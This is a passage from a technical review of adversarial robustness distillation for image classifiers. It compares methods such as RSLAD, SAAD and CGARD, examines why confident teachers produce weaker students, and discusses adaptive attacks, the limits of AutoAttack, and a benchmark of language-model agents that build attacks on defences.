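In the main RSLAD comparison, RSLAD trained for 300 epochs, ARD and IAD for 200, and TRADES for 100. Zi and colleagues therefore repeated the ResNet-18 experiments with 300 epochs for every method:

| Training method, 300 epochs | AutoAttack, best checkpoint | AutoAttack, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 44.73% | 40.99% |
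| TRADES | 49.50% | 47.59% |
| ARD | 49.70% | 48.72% |
| IAD | 49.54% | 48.60% |
| RSLAD | 51.49% | 51.32% |

Longer training explains little of RSLAD's gain, since its lead at the best checkpoint shrinks only from 2.26 to 1.99 points. The choice of checkpoint matters more, because TRADES has overfitted by the last checkpoint and RSLAD has not, which widens RSLAD's lead over TRADES to 3.73 points. Resistance to overfitting is useful because developers don't have to find the right moment to stop training, but stopping a baseline early gives much of the same benefit without a teacher.

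Zi et al. and Huang et al. both chose the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under PGD. This probably makes all the scores slightly too high, especially the PGD scores, but it affects students and baselines alike.

### Extra data, tuning and chance

A student can also benefit from data that was used to train its teacher but not the baseline. In some tests, Lee and colleagues used a teacher trained with images generated by a diffusion model. On CIFAR-100, the best ResNet-18 student reached 30.32% under AutoAttack with this teacher, compared with 28.87% with an LTD teacher. The LTD student is the fairer one to compare with ordinary baselines, and it still beat TRADES by almost seven points, although the TRADES baseline was another weak one, at 22.02%. Extra data does not explain the CIFAR-10 gains of RSLAD or AdaAD, which appeared with TRADES and LTD teachers trained without it.

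Tuning somewhat favoured IGDM. Lee and colleagues tuned the weight of their term for each experiment, choosing values from 0.2 to 220, but kept the published settings for the methods they compared it with. In the two cases where they list the alternatives, they reported the weight with the highest AutoAttack score. The neighbouring weights scored within a few tenths of a point, so this selection can explain only a small part of the gain.

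Chance is harder to rule out, because the main comparisons give a single figure for each method, not an average over repeated runs. With 10,000 test images, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of half a percentage point, although comparing two networks on the same images reduces the effect. Training adds more uncertainty. When Lee and colleagues repeated Huang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment with the same teacher and student architectures, AdaAD scored 52.47% instead of the published 51.37%, and AdaIAD scored 52.30% instead of 52.96%, which reversed the order of the two methods.

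## 2024–2026: why stronger teachers often give weaker students

Most papers on adversarial distillation from 2021 to 2024 used teachers with 53% to 58% accuracy under AutoAttack. RobustBench now offers CIFAR-10 networks with more than 70%, but Lee and Chung found that such teachers often produce students that are less robust than a network trained without a teacher.

### Fifteen teachers for the same student

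They took 15 teachers from RobustBench and used each to train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with six methods: ARD, IAD, RSLAD, AKD, AdaAD, and AdaAD with the IGDM term (called IGDM below). The table shows nine of the teachers, each named after the first author of the paper that introduced it. For comparison, a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES reached 46.46% under AutoAttack.

| Teacher | Architecture | Teacher, AutoAttack | Students, mean | Students, range |
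|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson | Wide ResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 43.17% | 41.73–44.75% |
| Wang | Wide ResNet-70-16 | 70.69% | 46.40% | 44.53–48.66% |
| Cui | Wide ResNet-28-10 | 67.73% | 48.10% | 45.87–50.79% |
| Rebuffi | Wide ResNet-70-16 | 64.20% | 50.20% | 47.75–52.28% |
| Gowal | Wide ResNet-28-10 | 63.38% | 42.05% | 40.85–44.26% |
| Carmon | Wide ResNet-28-10 | 59.53% | 48.50% | 45.94–51.53% |
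| Chen (LTD) | Wide ResNet-34-20 | 57.71% | 50.34% | 48.67–52.55% |
| Chen (LTD) | Wide ResNet-34-10 | 56.94% | 51.87% | 50.55–53.45% |
| Sehwag | ResNet-18 | 55.54% | 45.37% | 42.28–49.69% |

The second-weakest of the 15 teachers produced the best students, and the strongest produced some of the worst. Across all 15, the correlation between a teacher's robust accuracy and its students' mean robust accuracy is about −0.33. The students of five teachers averaged below TRADES.

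The two teachers that produced the best students are the LTD networks. Huang and colleagues had used them to test AdaAD, and Lee and colleagues had used them to test IGDM, so the gains they reported came from unusually favourable teachers.

Lee and Chung repeated the tests with the 73.71% teacher three times, using different random seeds, and added their own method, Sample-wise Adaptive Adversarial Distillation (SAAD). The last column gives results with the 57.71% LTD teacher:

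| Training method | PGD-20, 73.71% teacher | AutoAttack, 73.71% teacher | AutoAttack, 57.71% teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training (no teacher) | 42.34% | 40.85% | – |
| TRADES (no teacher) | 48.81% | 46.46% | – |
| ARD | 44.48% | 41.66% | 48.78% |
| IAD | 44.82% | 41.80% | 48.67% |
| AKD | 44.42% | 41.79% | 49.03% |
| RSLAD | 47.17% | 44.42% | 50.58% |
| AdaAD | 47.16% | 44.55% | 52.43% |
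| IGDM | 47.56% | 44.94% | 52.55% |
| SAAD | 53.39% | 50.34% | 52.69% |

Switching from the stronger teacher to the weaker one raised the scores of all six earlier methods by six to eight points, from below TRADES to above it. SAAD beat TRADES with both teachers, but its advantage over IGDM almost disappeared with the weaker one. RSLAD with the weaker teacher did slightly better than SAAD with the stronger one, so a suitable teacher can help as much as a better method.

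### How much the checkpoint matters

Lee and Chung do not state which checkpoint these figures come from, but it was probably the last. Their 40.85% for PGD adversarial training is close to the 40.99% that Zi and colleagues measured at the end of training, and well below the 44.73% they measured at that run's best checkpoint. The choice matters because the methods overfit to different degrees. With the 73.71% teacher, an RSLAD student's PGD-20 accuracy fell 5.44 points from its peak by the end of training, while a SAAD student's fell 0.93.

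The loss for TRADES can be estimated from figures in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026). Between the best and last checkpoints of a ResNet-18, 7.32% of test images lost their robustness to PGD-20 and 3.72% gained it, a net loss of 3.6 points. Adding each method's loss back gives peak accuracies of roughly 52.4% for TRADES, 52.6% for RSLAD and 54.3% for SAAD. Early stopping would then bring RSLAD level with TRADES and reduce SAAD's lead over TRADES under PGD-20 from 4.6 points to about 1.9. These figures are approximate because they combine separate training runs with slightly different settings.

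SAAD had another advantage in the main comparison, where only it averaged the student's weights across epochs, starting at epoch 95, which reduces overfitting. Lee and Chung tested the effect of this by applying weight averaging to every distillation method with the 63.38% Gowal teacher. IGDM rose from 44.76% to 48.18% under AutoAttack, and SAAD's lead over it fell from 5.6 points to 2.2. The other five methods reached between 46.0% and 46.6%, about the same as TRADES without averaging. Lee and Chung did not report TRADES with averaging, so SAAD's lead over it under the same conditions is unknown.

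### Smaller leads under AutoAttack

On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, AutoAttack reduced every method's advantage over TRADES. The following table gives the difference in percentage points, averaged over three seeds. The CIFAR-100 teacher had 42.66% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the Tiny-ImageNet teacher had 31.30%.

| Method | CIFAR-100, PGD-20 | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | Tiny-ImageNet, PGD-20 | Tiny-ImageNet, AutoAttack |
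|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | −0.15 | −1.48 | 9.47 | 6.57 |
| IAD | 0.09 | −1.32 | 9.80 | 7.23 |
| AKD | −0.77 | −1.71 | 6.44 | 4.40 |
| RSLAD | 2.15 | 0.34 | 10.54 | 8.09 |
| AdaAD | 2.88 | 0.83 | 11.65 | 8.78 |
| IGDM | 4.56 | 2.49 | 11.87 | 9.19 |
| SAAD | 7.59 | 5.26 | 12.80 | 10.09 |

On CIFAR-100, RSLAD kept only a sixth of its lead over TRADES. The remaining 0.34 points are not much larger than the standard deviation between seeds, which is 0.19 for RSLAD and 0.14 for TRADES. SAAD kept about two thirds of its lead.

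More than half of each drop on CIFAR-100 already appears under Carlini and Wagner's attack, where RSLAD's lead was 0.80 points. Students trained on soft labels therefore seem somewhat harder to attack through the cross-entropy loss than TRADES networks, so PGD overstates their robustness. The effect is small compared with the 28 to 43 points that early defences with softened labels lost under AutoAttack.

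The Tiny-ImageNet results don't fit the general claim about strong teachers. Lee and Chung classify this teacher as ineffective, which they define as producing students that fall short of TRADES on average. Yet all six earlier methods beat TRADES by at least four points, though TRADES was unusually weak here, at 13.33%. The same training recipe can evidently produce a good teacher on one dataset and a poor one on another.

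### The capacity-gap explanation

Zi and colleagues had already reported that as the teacher gets larger, the student's robustness first rises and then falls, an effect called robust saturation. The usual explanation is a capacity gap, meaning that a small student cannot reproduce the complicated function of a much larger network.

The results from the 15 teachers are strong evidence that the capacity gap is not the whole explanation. Four of the teachers were Wide ResNet-28-10s with about 36 million parameters each, but their students' average accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 41.81% to 48.50%. The Sehwag teacher had the same architecture as the student, so there was no capacity gap, yet its students averaged a point below TRADES. The Rebuffi teacher had 267 million parameters, more than 20 times as many as the student, and was one of the best teachers.

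### Confident teachers and transferable attacks

When an image was altered to attack the student, both good and bad teachers usually still classified it correctly, but the good teachers became less certain while the bad ones stayed almost as confident as before.

Lee and Chung call an image a transferable adversarial sample if the attack on the student moves the teacher's output far enough towards the output it would give under an attack on itself. With δ_S for the change that attacks the student and δ_T for the one that attacks the teacher, the condition is

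$$\mathrm{KL}\left(T(x+\delta_S)\,\|\,T(x)\right) \;\ge\; \mathrm{KL}\left(T(x+\delta_S)\,\|\,T(x+\delta_T)\right)$$

The teacher may still classify the image correctly. A strong teacher correctly classified more than 94% of even the fifth of training images it was least certain about.

They also measured adversarial variance, which is how much a student's behaviour under attack depends on its training data. They split CIFAR-10 into two halves, trained one student on each half with the same teacher, and attacked both students on the same test images. The variance is the average KL divergence between the geometric mean of the two predictions and each prediction. The expected loss under attack consists of this variance, the bias (the error of the average prediction) and any noise in the labels.

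These are the results for RSLAD students of four teachers:

| Teacher | Transferable samples | Adversarial variance | Drop from peak, PGD-20 | Student, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen (LTD), 56.94% | 98.1% | 0.0059 | 0.15 points | 52.21% |
| Rebuffi, 64.20% | 67.7% | 0.0267 | 0.20 points | 50.94% |
| Bartoldson, 73.71% | 19.9% | 0.0834 | 5.44 points | 44.07% |
| Gowal, 63.38% | 14.9% | 0.3058 | 7.01 points | 41.08% |

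Across all 15 teachers, the share of transferable samples correlates with the students' mean AutoAttack accuracy at about 0.94. It predicts that accuracy far better than the teacher's own robustness does.

An experiment with the Rebuffi teacher suggests that a teacher's confidence itself harms the student. Lee and Chung mixed increasing amounts of the correct label into this teacher's outputs, which made the outputs more confident without changing the teacher. The student's adversarial variance rose steadily, and so did its robust overfitting.

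The role of transferable samples is less clear, because their number depends on the student as well as the teacher. SAAD increased their share from 19.9% to 32.6% with the same teacher, so poor distillation may cause some of the shortage rather than result from it. The variance also partly measures confidence. If two students disagree about an image, the KL divergence is large when both are confident and small when both are unsure. Students of uncertain teachers would therefore have lower variance even if they disagreed just as often.

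Another experiment trained a student with RSLAD on all 50,000 images for 90 epochs, then continued with either all of them or a subset. Continuing with all the images gave 44.42% under AutoAttack. Continuing with only the 4,839 transferable images, less than a tenth of the data, gave almost the same robustness, 44.00%, while continuing with only the other images gave 43.05%. However, using fewer images also meant fewer weight updates and so less opportunity to overfit.

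### How SAAD uses the teacher's uncertainty

SAAD keeps every image but gives more weight to those on which the teacher is uncertain. The weight is the entropy of the teacher's output on the student's adversarial example:

$$w_i = -\sum_c T_c(x_i+\delta_S)\,\log T_c(x_i+\delta_S)$$

With ten classes, the entropy is 2.30 if all classes are equally likely and about 0.08 if one class has 99% of the probability and the others share the remainder equally. An image with such low entropy therefore has almost no influence on the student. The rest of the loss is the same as in AdaAD with IGDM.

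Entropy is a convenient substitute for the transferability test because it doesn't require a separate attack on the teacher. Using it to classify samples as transferable gave an area under the ROC curve of 0.772, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Lee and Chung also derive a lower bound on transferability, the entropy plus the logarithm of the smallest probability the teacher gives any class under attack, and acknowledge that it can be uninformative for confident teachers. The bound can never be positive, because with C classes the entropy is at most log C and the smallest probability is at most 1/C. The support for the weights therefore comes from the experiments.

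Those experiments do show that the teacher's response to the attack matters. When Lee and Chung used the entropy on clean images instead, AutoAttack accuracy with the 73.71% teacher fell from 50.34% to 48.11%. Adding the weights to plain ARD with the Gowal teacher raised accuracy under Carlini and Wagner's attack from 42.22% to 50.39% but lowered clean accuracy from 84.39% to 81.95%.

A variant called SAAD-C recovers some clean accuracy by training the student to copy the teacher on clean images, mainly those to which SAAD gives little weight. With the Gowal teacher, clean accuracy rose from 83.69% to 86.39% and AutoAttack accuracy fell from 50.35% to 49.72%.

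### Images a student cannot learn robustly

Transferability describes which teachers fail but doesn't explain why confidence is harmful. Lee and Chung (2026) propose that the harm comes from training images that a small network can't learn to classify robustly.

To find these images, they trained 60 networks of the same architecture, using six training methods with ten seeds each. They took each network at its peak robust accuracy and attacked the training images with ten steps of PGD. An image counts as robustly unlearnable if all 60 networks misclassified it and as learnable if all 60 classified it correctly. The counts for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, were:

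| Architecture | Unlearnable | Learnable |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 8,979 | 19,385 |
| ResNet-18 | 5,217 | 21,899 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | 1,697 | 19,610 |
| Wide ResNet-34-10 | 1,559 | 16,397 |

Larger networks have fewer unlearnable images, so a large teacher can be confident and correct about images that its student cannot handle. Some of the difference may be memorisation, though, since these are training images. The training method also has a large effect on which images a network fits. All ten Wide ResNet-28-10s trained with plain PGD adversarial training misclassified the same 2,816 images, while the figure for the same architecture with an LTD teacher was 9,744.

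### The theory

The theory uses a simple model of this mismatch. Each input consists of several patches, and its label is +1 or −1. One patch contains a signal that reveals the label, and the others contain random noise. The signal points in direction u in learnable examples and in a different direction, v, in a few unlearnable ones. The student is a two-layer network whose weights must stay perpendicular to v, so it cannot detect the signal in the unlearnable examples.

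Both teachers in the model are robust and confident on learnable examples. The "good" teacher cannot detect v either, so it gives each class 50% probability on unlearnable examples, while the "bad" teacher detects v and is confident about them.

For an example with label y, let f be the student's output on the attacked input x̃, f_T the teacher's output on the clean input x, and σ the function that turns an output into a probability. The derivative of the distillation loss is

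$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial (y f(\tilde{x}))} = \sigma\left(y f(\tilde{x})\right) - \sigma\left(y f_T(x)\right)$$

This derivative is the student's probability for the correct class minus the teacher's. On an unlearnable example, the student starts near 50%. The good teacher's target is also 50%, so the derivative is close to zero and training barely changes the student. The bad teacher's target is close to 100%, so the derivative is about −0.5 and training keeps pushing the student towards the correct class. The student cannot use v, so it memorises the only other thing that distinguishes the example, its noise.

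The main theorem says that, with high probability, the student learns u with either teacher, but the outcomes then diverge:

- **Good teacher:** the student's response to noise stays as small as it was at the start, and its error under attack on new learnable examples approaches zero.
- **Bad teacher:** the student memorises the noise of at least one unlearnable example, and its error under attack is at least about one half.

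Memorised noise causes errors on new examples because the student responds strongly to a pattern that has nothing to do with the label, and an attacker can add that pattern to any input.

Lee and Chung prove the same split for adversarial training without a teacher, which succeeds if all the examples are learnable and fails if a few are not. With a bad teacher, the gradient on unlearnable examples is almost identical to the one from ordinary labels, so distillation is effectively adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, ARD with the confident Gowal teacher scored 40.79% under AutoAttack, compared with 40.85% for PGD adversarial training.

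The theorem relies on strong assumptions. By construction, the student cannot detect v at all, whereas some features may only be harder for a real network to learn. The dimension must grow roughly with the square of the number of training examples, and the result for the good teacher covers a long but limited training time.

### Tests of the theory

In a simulation with 200 examples, adversarial training and distillation from the bad teacher both reached 100% robust accuracy on the training data while test accuracy collapsed. Distillation from the good teacher prevented this. The inputs had patches of 100 dimensions, far fewer than the theorem requires, so the effect seems to extend beyond the proven case.

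Lee and Chung then built CIFAR-10 training sets in which up to 20% of the images came from the unlearnable set. As this share increased, robust test accuracy fell for PGD adversarial training and for ARD with the Gowal teacher. With an LTD teacher it stayed stable even at 20%.

The most direct evidence of memorisation comes from a test that shuffled the labels of the unlearnable images before training a ResNet-18 with PGD adversarial training. The network still reached nearly 100% robust accuracy on the shuffled labels, and its robust test accuracy followed almost the same curve as with the correct ones. Shuffling the labels of an equal number of learnable images seriously harmed robust test accuracy. The correct labels of unlearnable images thus seem to contribute almost nothing to robustness on new images.

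The theory also predicts that the choice of teacher matters less under a weaker attack, because fewer images are unlearnable. At a perturbation limit of 2/255, ResNet-18 had only 38 unlearnable images, and students of four teachers had robust accuracies between 79.46% and 81.42%. At 8/255, there were 5,217 such images, and the students' accuracies ranged from 41.85% to 55.47%.

These results lead to a way of choosing a teacher in advance. The method trains one reference network with PGD adversarial training, finds the training images that this network misclassifies under attack at its peak, and measures the teacher's average entropy on those adversarial examples. Across 19 teachers, the correlation between this entropy and the student's final robust accuracy was above 0.9. Unlike the share of transferable samples, this measure does not require training a student with each teacher. However,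 it predicts accuracy at the end of training, so it may be less useful with early stopping.

LTD teachers do well on this measure, with an average entropy of about 1.9 out of a possible 2.3. They learned from softened labels, which probably explains much of their uncertainty. It is still unclear why other highly robust networks become so confident.

### Overfitting without gradient masking

Gradient masking does not appear to explain the weak students, because their accuracy is already low under PGD. With masking, they would look robust under PGD and then fail under AutoAttack. An ARD student of the 73.71% teacher falls from 44.48% under PGD-20 to 41.66% under AutoAttack, a drop of 2.8 points. With the 57.71% LTD teacher, the drop is 3.4 points. Gradient-free attacks on students of the Gowal teacher were also weaker than AutoAttack, as expected when gradients are usable.

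The pattern fits robust overfitting. Lee and Chung compared a confident teacher, a Wide ResNet-70-16 with 66.10% accuracy under AutoAttack, with the 57.71% LTD teacher. The figures are averages over ARD, IAD, RSLAD, AdaAD and IGDM:

| | Confident teacher | Uncertain teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's entropy on unlearnable images | 0.059 | 1.882 |
| Final test accuracy, PGD-20 | 42.46% | 54.97% |
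| Final test accuracy, AutoAttack | 40.68% | 50.59% |
| Gap between training and test robustness | 53.20 points | 28.13 points |
| Drop from peak to final test robustness | 7.23 points | 0.53 points |

The confident teacher's students were robust on about 96% of the training images by the end, but on only 42% of the test images.

Late overfitting explains just over half of the difference between the two teachers. Adding back the accuracy lost after each peak gives peak accuracies of about 49.7% and 55.5%, so a gap of nearly six points would remain even with perfect early stopping. Some memorisation may already have occurred by the peak. The uncertain teacher's softer labels may also contain more useful information about the classes, as Hinton and colleagues argued for ordinary distillation.

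In self-distillation, a network can be a good or bad teacher depending on when in training it is saved. Lee and Chung trained one ResNet-18 with PGD adversarial training and saved it at its peak and again at the end. The peak version reduced overfitting when used to teach a new ResNet-18, while the final version made it worse.

### Other methods from 2025 and 2026

Several other recent papers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 report AutoAttack, so weak attacks are less of a concern than they were in 2019. Their comparisons are often less convincing, because the gains are small and rest on single training runs. In Lee and Chung's repeated runs, the standard deviation of AutoAttack accuracy across three seeds ranged from 0.03 to 0.60 points, with a median of about 0.16. These figures give an idea of how large a gain has to be to stand out from variation between seeds.

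*DARD* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a ResNet-18 on the average of the teacher's outputs for clean and attacked images, using a modified PGD that gradually focuses more on images where the attack has already succeeded. On CIFAR-10, DARD beat PGD adversarial training by 2.95 points under PGD-20 but by only 1.12 under AutoAttack. ARD, trained for comparison, beat the same baseline by 1.03 points under PGD-20 but trailed it by 0.85 under AutoAttack, so an evaluation that relied on PGD would have suggested that ARD's teacher helped.

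The AutoAttack test may also have been too weak. Zou and colleagues describe a version without FAB, and they ran all multi-step attacks for 20 iterations instead of the standard 100. They did not include TRADES in their comparison, and their best student's 47.75% is below the roughly 49.2% that three earlier papers reported for a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES.

Some methods aim mainly at clean accuracy. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks* (Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues, 2026) adds an ordinary teacher to an existing method that copies a robust teacher's internal features. The ordinary teacher provides the soft labels for clean images and the robust one for attacked images. In the better of two versions, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 83.25% to 84.02%, while AutoAttack accuracy went from 51.81% to 51.89%. The AutoAttack difference is eight test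 images out of 10,000, so we can conclude only that robustness stayed about the same.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness Through Adaptive Learning-Driven Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation* (Ullah, Zaidi and Munir, 2025) trains a student on clean images only, using several adversarially trained teachers and giving the better teachers more weight on each image. The experiments used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of small pictures of clothing. Earlier students trained on clean images had little or no robustness under AutoAttack on harder datasets, so success on these two would not show that the method works more generally.

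*Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples* (Li, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) proposed CGARD, which searches for two altered versions of each image. The first is adversarial for the student, and the second must leave the teacher at least as confident in the correct class as it was on the clean image. The search adjusts both versions to maximize the difference between the student's output on the first and the teacher's output on the second. Training then pulls the student's output on the first version towards the teacher's outputs on both.

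The teacher was a Wide ResNet-34-10 with 54.33% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 29.19% on CIFAR-100. CGARD had the highest AutoAttack accuracy of any student in all four settings:

| Dataset and student | CGARD | Best earlier distillation method | Gain | Best network without a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 52.46% | 52.02% (AdaAD) | 0.44 | 50.01% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 50.86% | 50.28% (RSLAD) | 0.58 | 47.12% |
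| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 28.49% | 28.00% (RSLAD) | 0.49 | 26.04% |
| CIFAR-100, MobileNetV2 | 27.66% | 26.94% (RSLAD) | 0.72 | 24.64% |

Li and colleagues don't report repeated runs. If each method had the median standard deviation of 0.16 points, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.23, and CGARD's gains of 0.44 to 0.72 points would probably be real. But RSLAD, the strongest competitor in three of the four settings, varied by up to 0.60 points in Lee and Chung's tests, and with that much variation any one of these gains could easily be chance. Chance is less likely to explain gains in all four settings. On CIFAR-10, CGARD also lost about one point of clean accuracy compared with the best earlier method.

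The gain over training without a teacher is larger and more certain. CGARD beat the best network trained without one by 2.5 to 3.7 points. That network used squeeze training, a form of adversarial training that searches for two versions of each image. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, CGARD led squeeze training by 2.5 points and TRADES by 4.8. ARD scored 50.01% in that setting, the same as squeeze training, so its robust teacher gave it no advantage over a better form of adversarial training.

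## 2020–2026: attacks fitted to one defence, and guarantees against every attack

Recent papers on distillation mostly measure their gains with AutoAttack, which applies the same procedure to every network. An adaptive attack is designed for one defence. The attacker starts with full knowledge of that defence, including its code and training loss, works out why ordinary attacks fail on it, and designs one that avoids the problem. Carlini and Wagner did this when they divided a distilled network's logits by the training temperature. AutoAttack is not adaptive in this sense, although its APGD component adjusts the step size during the attack and the A in FAB stands for "adaptive". It can respond only to the network's outputs and gradients.

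### Thirteen defences

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) put the share of new defences that came with an adaptive test at close to zero in 2017, one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences, each to illustrate a different idea, and circumvented all of them. At least three of the original papers had no adaptive test. Most of the others had one but still overestimated the defence's robustness. Twelve of the thirteen groups behind the defences replied and confirmed the new results.

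These are six of the defences, all tested on CIFAR-10. The limit was 8/255 except for the ensemble trained for diversity, where it was 0.01, or about 2.5/255.

| Defence | Original test | Fitted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Only the strongest activations kept, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Ensemble with error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble trained for diversity | 48.4% | 0% |
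| Averaging over mixtures with other images | about 57% | 43.9% |
| Random pixel removal and repair, with adversarial training | about 50% | 32% |
| Adversarially trained detectors | 55% | 37% |

The last three networks in the table kept some robustness, but adversarial training explains it. The network that averages over mixtures had 42.5% without the averaging. The networks with pixel repair and with detectors were less robust than adversarial training alone would make them, as was the first network. As with thermometer encoding, the attack used in training was probably too weak.

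Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques. For each defence, they read the paper and the code, wrote down reasons why the original test might have failed, and tried the simplest attack that would check them, adding complexity only if that attack failed. The original test's loss function was often at fault. A good loss is consistent, meaning that a higher value always brings the attack closer to success. The detector defence, for example, gives each class a score and predicts the class with the highest one. The original adaptive attack on it was designed to raise the highest score among the wrong classes, but raising every score equally would also do this and leave the prediction unchanged. The fitted attack instead raised the score of one wrong class at a time relative to the others.

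The original test of the defence that averages over mixtures had a different problem. It ran several attacks, each of which failed, and averaged the resulting images. Tramèr and colleagues instead ran a single attack through the whole mixing procedure, following the gradient of the averaged output at every step.

### Smoothing a jagged loss

The first defence in the table is Xiao and colleagues' network, whose output jumps when tiny changes to the image switch activations on and off. The original tests used gradient attacks of 20 to 40 steps and adversarial examples transferred from another network.

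Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss fluctuated instead of rising, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then moved an image slightly in a random direction and plotted the gap between the correct logit and the highest wrong one. Within a change of 0.1% of the pixel range, the gap stayed almost constant, jumped, and stayed almost constant again. A gradient gives only the slope of one flat stretch, not the location or size of the jumps around it.

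Their final attack measured the slope over a wider area. At each step it averaged over 20,000 random changes to the image, with a standard deviation of 8/255, so that the individual jumps largely cancelled out. After 100 steps, accuracy was down to 0.16%. The attack evaluates the network about two million times per image, whereas Square Attack stops after 5,000 evaluations, which helps explain why AutoAttack had left Xiao and colleagues' network with 18.50% accuracy.

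### A relative of defensive distillation

Pang and colleagues replaced the cross-entropy loss with one that pulls an image's features towards a fixed point μ for the correct class. A network g computes these features and predicts the class whose point is nearest to them. To run standard attacks on the network, the team used the negative distances as logits.

Tramèr and colleagues found that the largest logit was usually near 0 and the others near −200. This reminded them of defensive distillation, so they divided the logits by a large constant. Accuracy under attack fell from 24% to 18%, which showed that the size of the logits had hidden part of the defence's weakness.

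To expose the rest, they stopped using softmax. For each wrong class t in turn, the attack minimised

$$\| g(x') - \mu_t \|_2^2$$

which pulls the features of the attacked image x′ directly towards the target class's point. This loss has a useful gradient with respect to the features until they reach the target, and accuracy fell below 0.5%.

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that evaluators should distrust cross-entropy attacks whenever a defence changes the training loss. Adversarial distillation also changes the loss, but the effect on its students seems much milder, since PGD with cross-entropy typically overstates their robustness by a few points rather than tens.

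### Can a fixed test be enough?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no automated tool can fully evaluate a defence. For any fixed attack, someone can build a fragile network that stops it. Researchers can do this by accident if they keep adjusting a defence until its score improves. AutoAttack had already covered four of the thirteen defences. On two of those four, it succeeded only partly, while the fitted attacks succeeded completely. AutoAttack also cannot run directly on defences that detect and reject adversarial examples.

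Croce and Hein intended AutoAttack more modestly, as a minimum test that every new defence should pass. The two positions are compatible because a defence's score under any attack is only an upper bound on its robustness.

A fixed test has an advantage over adaptive attacks when comparing similar networks. The strength of an adaptive attack depends on the skill and patience of its designer, so a two-point difference between two defences might only mean that one attacker tried harder. Most claims about adversarial distillation concern differences of this size.

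### A front end that defeats AutoAttack

Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, documented a much larger failure. They placed a small denoising front end before an ordinary classifier and adversarially trained only the front end, for at most one epoch at a very low learning rate. The front end was fully differentiable and barely altered the images.

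On CIFAR-10, a non-robust ResNet-18 with such a front end kept 88% accuracy under 50-step PGD with five restarts. AutoAttack's gradient attacks reduced accuracy to 75%, but Square Attack reduced it to 1%, so the full AutoAttack would have shown that this network was not robust.

Square Attack stopped working when Boytsov and colleagues combined three such networks and picked one at random for each evaluation. The attack keeps a change if the loss improves, but here the loss can also improve because a different network was picked. The table shows results for underlying classifiers adversarially trained at a limit of 2/255 or 8/255, all attacked at a limit of 8/255. For the fitted attack, Boytsov and colleagues created adversarial examples on the classifier without its front end, then tried them on the whole system.

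| Network | Clean | AutoAttack's gradient attacks | With Square Attack added | Fitted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single, 2/255 | 95.2% | 92.4% | 41.0% | 15.2% |
| Random ensemble, 2/255 | 94.4% | 92.4% | 90.8% | 18.2% |
| Single, 8/255 | 84.8% | 82.6% | 60.8% | 43.6% |
| Random ensemble, 8/255 | 84.8% | 82.2% | 80.2% | 45.2% |

The figures come from 500 test images, so the margin of error is up to 4.4 points, far less than the gaps between the last two columns. AutoAttack's estimate of the first ensemble's robustness was more than 70 points too high.

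AutoAttack works on some randomised networks but fails when their gradients are also masked, so randomness alone does not explain the failure. Boytsov and colleagues also built random ensembles from three different architectures without front ends. AutoAttack reduced the most robust of these to 47% accuracy, somewhat less than the 52% its members averaged when attacked individually with PGD.

RobustBench does not accept randomised networks, but this rule would not exclude the single networks in the table, which always give the same output for the same image. AutoAttack still overestimated the robust accuracy of the one trained at 8/255 by 17 points, although the large drop caused by Square Attack would have triggered AutoAttack's warning that the result may be unreliable. These networks also show that training alone can cause a network to mask its gradients, without any unusual component.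 The ordinary design of an adversarially distilled student therefore does not rule out masking.

### Stronger general attacks

Some newer attacks are designed to beat AutoAttack on all networks. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, the margin decomposition attack gave lower accuracy than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended networks. This count does not show how much lower the accuracy was. The attack targets imbalanced gradients, so it should help most on networks that have them.

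No known attack does much better than AutoAttack on ordinary adversarially trained networks. For the standard TRADES and PGD networks, RobustBench lists no accuracy below AutoAttack's, although it includes only attacks that someone has submitted. Qin and colleagues' test, which used much more computation, had also come within 0.03 points of AutoAttack's result. A stronger general attack would probably lower the measured robustness of both distilled students and their baselines slightly, and could reverse a lead of a few tenths of a point.

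*Auto-ART* also cites evidence that TRADES can mask gradients with some settings. PGD would then overstate the baseline's robustness, and a student could look worse by comparison than it is. This may be one reason why a student's lead over TRADES sometimes grows under AutoAttack.

### Attacks built by AI agents

Adaptive attacks take experts time to design, and language models may be able to do this work instead. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AutoAdvExBench* on 75 implementations of defences. They searched more than 600,000 papers for defences with public code and got 51 implementations to run. The other 24 were published defences that had been rewritten for a self-study course to make them easy to analyse.

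An agent receives the code and 1,000 images, and has to return altered images within the usual limits. It breaks a defence if accuracy on them is less than half of clean accuracy. Carlini and colleagues divided the work into four steps. The table shows how many of the 51 research implementations Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on this set, got through each step:

| Step | Defences |
|---|---|
| Run the defended network on an image | 31 |
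| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Find a useful gradient with FGSM | 13 |
| Break the defence with a multi-step attack | 11 |

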